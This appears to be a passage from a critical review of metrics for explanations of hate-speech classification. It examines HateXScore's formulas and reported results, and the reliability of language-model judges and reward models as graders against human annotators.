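- **Quotation faithfulness (QF).** The program finds the words that the explanation takes from the post, masks them in the post and runs the model again. If *D* is the absolute difference between *p* before and after masking, QF is *D* for a hateful verdict and 1 − *D* for a harmless one. An explanation that quotes nothing, or the entire post, gets 0.
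- **Target-group identification (TGI).** This is 1 if the explanation names a group from a chosen list. The default list is the United Nations' list of groups that hate speech targets, and users can switch to lists based on the rules of Meta, YouTube or Twitter. For hateful posts, the program also checks that the explanation's grammar connects the group to the hateful content.
- **Consistency check (CC).** For a hateful verdict, this is 1 if QF is at least 0.3 and TGI is 1. For a harmless verdict, it is 1 if QF is below 0.3 and TGI is 0.

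HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4.

Suppose a model flags the hiring sentence and writes, "'Lower our standards' implies that women are less qualified. The text is hateful." If masking the quoted words lowers *p* from 0.85 to 0.25, QF is 0.6. The explanation states a conclusion, names women and passes the consistency check, so its score is (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.9.

QF applies the deletion test for highlighted words to free text. But the model may have reacted to the quoted words for a reason other than the one it gives. Suppose the model flags the hiring sentence only because of the word "women". The program treats words that the explanation shares with the post as quoted, so it masks "women" too. The probability falls, and the unfaithful explanation gets a high QF.

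The same matching rule favors explanations that repeat more of a hateful post, because the program then masks more of the post and *p* is likely to fall further. An explanation that quotes the whole post scores 0, but this rule doesn't apply if it leaves out even one word.

The components also affect the score unequally, despite their equal weights. On the four English datasets in the paper, every model had an HTC of at least 0.995, so nearly every explanation gets 0.25 from HTC. For hateful verdicts, CC depends entirely on QF and TGI, so an explanation that doesn't name the group loses up to half the total score. The score also jumps at the QF threshold. An explanation that names a group scores 0.57 with a QF of 0.29 and 0.83 with a QF of 0.31. Hu and Lee tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the ranking of models stays similar only up to 0.3, the value they chose.

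### Harmless posts don't fit the printed formulas

A harmless verdict reasonably gets a high QF when masking the quoted words changes *p* little. But the consistency rule, as printed, requires QF to be *below* 0.3 for such a verdict, so it passes only if masking moves *p* by more than 0.7 or the explanation has no usable quotation.

Suppose a post complains about the rain and is full of swear words. A model correctly explains that the post swears about "the rain" and attacks nobody, and concludes that it is non-hateful. If masking "the rain" changes *p* by 0.05, QF is 0.95, but TGI and CC are both 0, so this good explanation scores only 0.49. Adding "and it has nothing to do with women" would raise the score to 0.74, because the explanation would then name a group. Under the printed formulas, no explanation of a non-hateful verdict can score above 0.75.

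The published results exceed this limit. In an appendix, Hu and Lee repeat their experiment with two worked examples in the prompt. On HASOC, a set of 1,592 posts from a 2020 detection contest, GPT-4o then had an accuracy of 0.504 and an F1 of 0.057. (The paper calls this macro-F1, but a value that low is possible only for the hateful class alone.) These figures imply that GPT-4o labelled only about 30 posts hateful, including about 24 of the 807 that are. Since it labelled about 98% of the posts "harmless", its average HateXScore could not have been above 0.76, but the paper reports 0.933.

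So the program must have used another rule. Reversing the inequality for QF wouldn't explain the figures. In the main HASOC results, without worked examples, about 86% of GPT-4o's verdicts were harmless, its TGI was 0.527 and its CC was 0.949. CC would be at most about 0.61 if harmless verdicts could pass only when the explanation named no group, and at most 0.527 if they could pass only when it named one. The simplest rule that fits is that a harmless verdict passes whenever QF is at least 0.3, whatever the explanation says about groups. This is a guess that could be checked against the code.

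If the guess is right, a model can score well by calling everything harmless. Masking a few innocuous words rarely changes a harmless verdict, so QF is high and the model automatically passes the consistency check. Hu and Lee attribute GPT-4o's score on HASOC to "strong causal evidence", but for most of its verdicts a high QF means that the quoted words made almost no difference.

Some of the worked cases don't fit the printed rules either. One post reads only "hate white people", and the explanation quotes all three words. QF should be 0 under the rule against quoting the entire post, but the paper sets it to 1 and gives the explanation a perfect total. For another post, which demands a 75% cut in immigration, the paper's table lists a QF of 0 and a TGI of 1, while the accompanying text reverses the two scores.

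Hu and Lee also don't say how they obtained the probability *p* for GPT-4o. The prompt asks for an explanation followed by a verdict. They could have used the probability of the verdict's token or asked the model for a number. They don't say whether the model wrote a new explanation for the masked post, either. If the old explanation was still in the model's context, it would influence the second verdict and probably make *D* smaller. Every worked case in the paper has a QF of exactly 0 or 1. This would fit a simple check of whether the verdict changed, but it may just be rounding.

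### Where accuracy and explanation scores part

Hu and Lee scored explanations by seven models on six datasets, four in English, one in Chinese and one in Korean. The models are GPT-4o and six small open ones, all well behind the current generation. These are some of the results without worked examples:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | QF | TGI | CC | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
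| HateCheck, Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.240 | 0.551 |
| HateCheck, Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.822 | 0.745 | 0.800 |
| Latent Hatred, GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.829 |
| HASOC, GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.850 | 0.527 | 0.949 | 0.832 |
| HASOC, Gemma-27B | 0.646 | 0.295 | 0.551 | 0.711 | 0.639 |

Mistral and Qwen are almost equally accurate on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, but their HateXScores differ by 0.25. They name groups about equally often, so the gap comes from the quotations. Mistral's explanations may quote irrelevant words, as Hu and Lee suggest, which would lower QF because of a fault in the explanation. But QF could also be low because Mistral quotes the right words and still calls the sentence hateful after they are masked, based on what is left. That would be a property of the classifier. Or Mistral may quote whole sentences,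 which would also lower QF but would be a habit of style, and a natural one when the sentences are short.

Larger models didn't reliably explain better by this measure. On HateXplain, accuracy rose from 0.310 for Gemma-2B to 0.571 for Gemma-27B, while QF rose only from 0.294 to 0.365. Gemma-9B had the highest QF of the three, at 0.447.

### The check by three experts

Three annotators with experience in moderating hate speech judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, half for hateful and half for non-hateful examples. They decided whether each one quoted words that influenced the verdict and whether it named the right group. Hu and Lee then turned the metric's QF into a yes or no at the 0.3 threshold and added the metric as a fourth rater:

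| Fleiss' kappa | Three people | Three people and the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Group | 0.731 | 0.746 |

Agreement rises when the metric is added as a fourth rater alongside the three people. Fleiss' kappa is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and the fourth rater adds three pairs to the existing three. The metric's average agreement with a person must therefore be about 0.81 on quotations and 0.76 on groups, slightly higher than people's agreement with each other.

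This is good evidence that the program can find quotations and group names in GPT-4o's explanations. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a person can see whether a quotation looks relevant but not whether it changed the model's verdict. The annotators also didn't rate the explanations' overall quality, so the study has no correlation to compare with the 0.32 for ROUGE-L or the 0.50 for BLEURT on Latent Hatred. The study covers only the model with the best explanations, and the program may miss mistakes that poorer models make.

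Hu and Lee also looked at cases where the model's verdict conflicted with the dataset's label. The annotators agreed with the model 74.8% of the time when the HateXScore was above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. A moderation team could use such a score to find labels to recheck.

The result is less impressive as evidence about explanations. If the explanation for a hateful verdict names no protected group, TGI and CC are both 0, so the score can't exceed 0.5. If it does name one, the score exceeds 0.5 if masking has any effect. Whether a score exceeds 0.5 therefore depends mostly on whether the explanation names a protected group, and the prompt defines hate speech as an attack on a group. Annotators would probably accept more hateful verdicts on posts with an identifiable target even if they never saw an explanation.

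But the annotators did see the explanations and the model's verdict, and a convincing explanation can change how people judge a post even when the explanation is wrong. Having other annotators judge the same posts without explanations would show how much the explanations influenced the judgements. The paper also does not report the number of conflicts. GPT-4o's accuracy on the three datasets in the sample suggests there were 140 to 190, and its average scores on those datasets are above 0.8, so the 22.7% may rest on few cases.

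### Nothing checks the implied statement

The score is still 0.9 if we change the explanation of the hiring sentence to "'Lower our standards' implies that women are less funny. The text is hateful." This is because the program masks the same words and finds the same group. ROUGE-L, by contrast, lowered the score for this mistake from 1.00 to 0.75.

An explanation that names the wrong group could also pass, because the printed formula checks only whether the explanation names some group on the list, not whether the post is about that group. Hu and Lee say they tested the metric by damaging explanations, including inserting groups that the post doesn't mention. Their printed example shows two other kinds of damage, a quotation that isn't in the post and a missing group name, each lowering the score from 1.0 to 0.5. The undamaged explanation in that example describes a post insulting members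 of the Ku Klux Klan as hate speech against White people. It gets a perfect score, although many readers would reject that reading and the dataset labels the post non-hateful.

HateXScore is therefore best at catching incomplete explanations. Checking whether the hiring sentence implies "women are less qualified" requires interpreting both texts.

### Asking another model for a grade

A language model used as a judge can at least attempt this. The usual prompt contains the post, the explanation and a rubric, which describes what each grade means. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, use a scale from 1, for an explanation that is misleading or made up, to 5, for one that is precise, clear and leaves nothing out. The judge outputs only a number, with no reasoning. (The rubric calls a good explanation "faithful", but this means true to the post, not to what drove a model's decision.)

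Their test has a built-in ranking. Four open models explained 30,899 posts from Sap and colleagues' corpus three times each, with more help every time:

1. the post alone;
2. the post and whether annotators considered it offensive;
3. for offensive posts, also the target group and the stereotype that annotators had written down.

Vecchi and colleagues expected the third explanation to be the best and the first the worst, so they counted a metric as right when it gave the higher score to the explanation written with more help. The table compares the same four models as judges with ArmoRM, a reward model, and with HARM, their own system. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score any response with a single number, and developers use such models to train chatbots. The last column shows how often people preferred the explanation written with more help, in a sample of 200 posts.

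| Comparison | Judges | ArmoRM | HARM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 3 over 2, offensive posts | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The judges appear far less accurate than a coin toss, but probably mostly because ties count as wrong. A judge that picked 4 or 5 at random would grade the two explanations equally half the time and be right in only 25% of pairs. Low accuracy here therefore means that a five-point scale is too coarse to separate explanations of similar quality, not that the judges preferred the worse one. The share of ties would be useful to know.

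ArmoRM's scores are continuous, so ties affect it much less, and its 0.28 suggests that it really does score explanations higher when they leave out the stereotype. Vecchi and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting explanations by hand. One explained that a joke about an Ethiopian athlete implies that Ethiopians are thin and starving. When this was rewritten to mention only "stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance", ArmoRM's score rose from 0.078 to 0.122. The average rise across the rewritten explanations was 37%. Percentages are a poor measure for scores this close to zero, but higher scores for leaving out the stereotype are a problem for anyone who wants explanations that spell out the implied statement. The judges' grades correlated much more weakly with how offensive or negative an explanation sounds, at most about 0.27 in either direction, compared with 0.45 for ArmoRM.

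HARM reweights 19 ratings that ArmoRM produces, such as coherence and complexity, so that explanations written with more help score higher. It gets 0.87 on this test, but people preferred the third explanation to the first only 61% of the time, so a metric that always agreed with them would get 0.61. HARM evidently detects whether an explanation was written with the annotations, which is easier than predicting which explanation readers prefer. The human figures are also noisy, since Vecchi and colleagues discarded 257 of the 600 annotations for poor quality.

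### High agreement can come from easy cases

An earlier study seems much more favourable to judges. In 2024, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 100 human-written explanations from Latent Hatred for informativeness and clarity, and compared its ratings with those of their trained research assistants. They concluded that the model agrees well with people on coarse scales. The table compares its F1 with that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer:

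| Scale | Informativeness: GPT-3.5 | Informativeness: baseline | Clarity: GPT-3.5 | Clarity: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Three levels | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Seven points | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

On the coarsest scale, GPT-3.5 did no better than a baseline that calls every explanation good, because nearly all of them were. It improved most on the baseline on the seven-point scale, although its F1 was lowest there. Its typical error on that scale was still slightly larger than the baseline's (0.86 against 0.80 points for informativeness), so it gave the exact rating more often but was further off when it was wrong.

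The same caution applies to newer figures. Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, report that a language-model judge agreed with annotators on 98.0% and 96.7% of judgements about model-written stereotypes, in two samples of 50 cases. The judge and the annotators both approved nearly all the cases. If each approved about 97%, the two figures would correspond to kappas of only about 0.66 and 0.43, and these values would depend on a handful of cases.

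Chance-corrected figures can mislead in the opposite direction. When Damo and colleagues used language models to grade replies to hate speech, several of the alphas for correctness and safety were negative, although raters were within one point of each other at least 83% of the time. This happened because almost every reply had the same grade. A test set with enough bad explanations would address both problems. Researchers could create bad explanations by swapping the target group or the stereotype in good ones, then check whether the judge lowers its grade.

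Judges may also misread the post itself. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model classifying texts as hateful or not matched the human labels 86.4% of the time. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. A judge with the same tendency would probably approve an explanation that invents a stereotype for a harmless remark, as models in this field already do.

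### Judges agree with each other more than with experts

Taking a majority vote among several models may not help. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open models on 1,400 expert-graded, human-written replies to hateful messages. The task is close to judging explanations, because a good reply also has to respond to what a message implies. The best agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.19 for grades and 0.25 for choosing the better of two replies. Two of the models agreed with each other at 0.76 on which reply was more coherent, but neither agreed with the experts above 0.21.

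Agreement is low partly because the experts' grades varied little, with 95% of their coherence grades at 1 or 2 out of 5. But that narrow range can't explain why the models agree so well with each other. They apparently share a standard that differs from the experts', perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. A majority vote among such models would mostly repeat the mistakes they share.

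Agreement with people improved when Alali and colleagues had the model grade each reply separately and compared the grades, instead of asking it which of two replies was better. For two replies to the same message, this raised the kappa for coherence from 0.25 to 0.35 with Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 0.07 to 0.34 with Mixtral 8×7B. Separate grading also removes position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, but not the tendency to favour longer or better-formatted text. Neither this study nor *HARM* used a leading commercial model as a judge, so stronger judges may well agree better with people.

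A stronger judge model still needs a clear definition of what it is grading. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that researchers should break a disputed concept into observable parts before asking a judge to measure it. This is hard even for people who study the subject. An expert gave three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric the lowest possible mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. OpenAI's o3 model wrote two of them, and Agarwal and colleagues adapted the third from a published definition. A rubric that asks only for a "clear and accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide whether a vague mention of stereotypes is enough.

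The choice of judge can also determine which of two systems appears better. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By picking a convenient model and prompt, a researcher could make a nonexistent difference look statistically significant in 94% of cases. The study used labels rather than grades for explanations, but comparing two explanation systems relies on the same kind of statistical test.

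The rate of such false positives was around 10% with only 100 human labels and no model, but 30% to 40% when Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. When comparing how well two systems explain harm, careful human ratings of a hundred explanations may be safer evidence than a model judge's grades for the whole test set.
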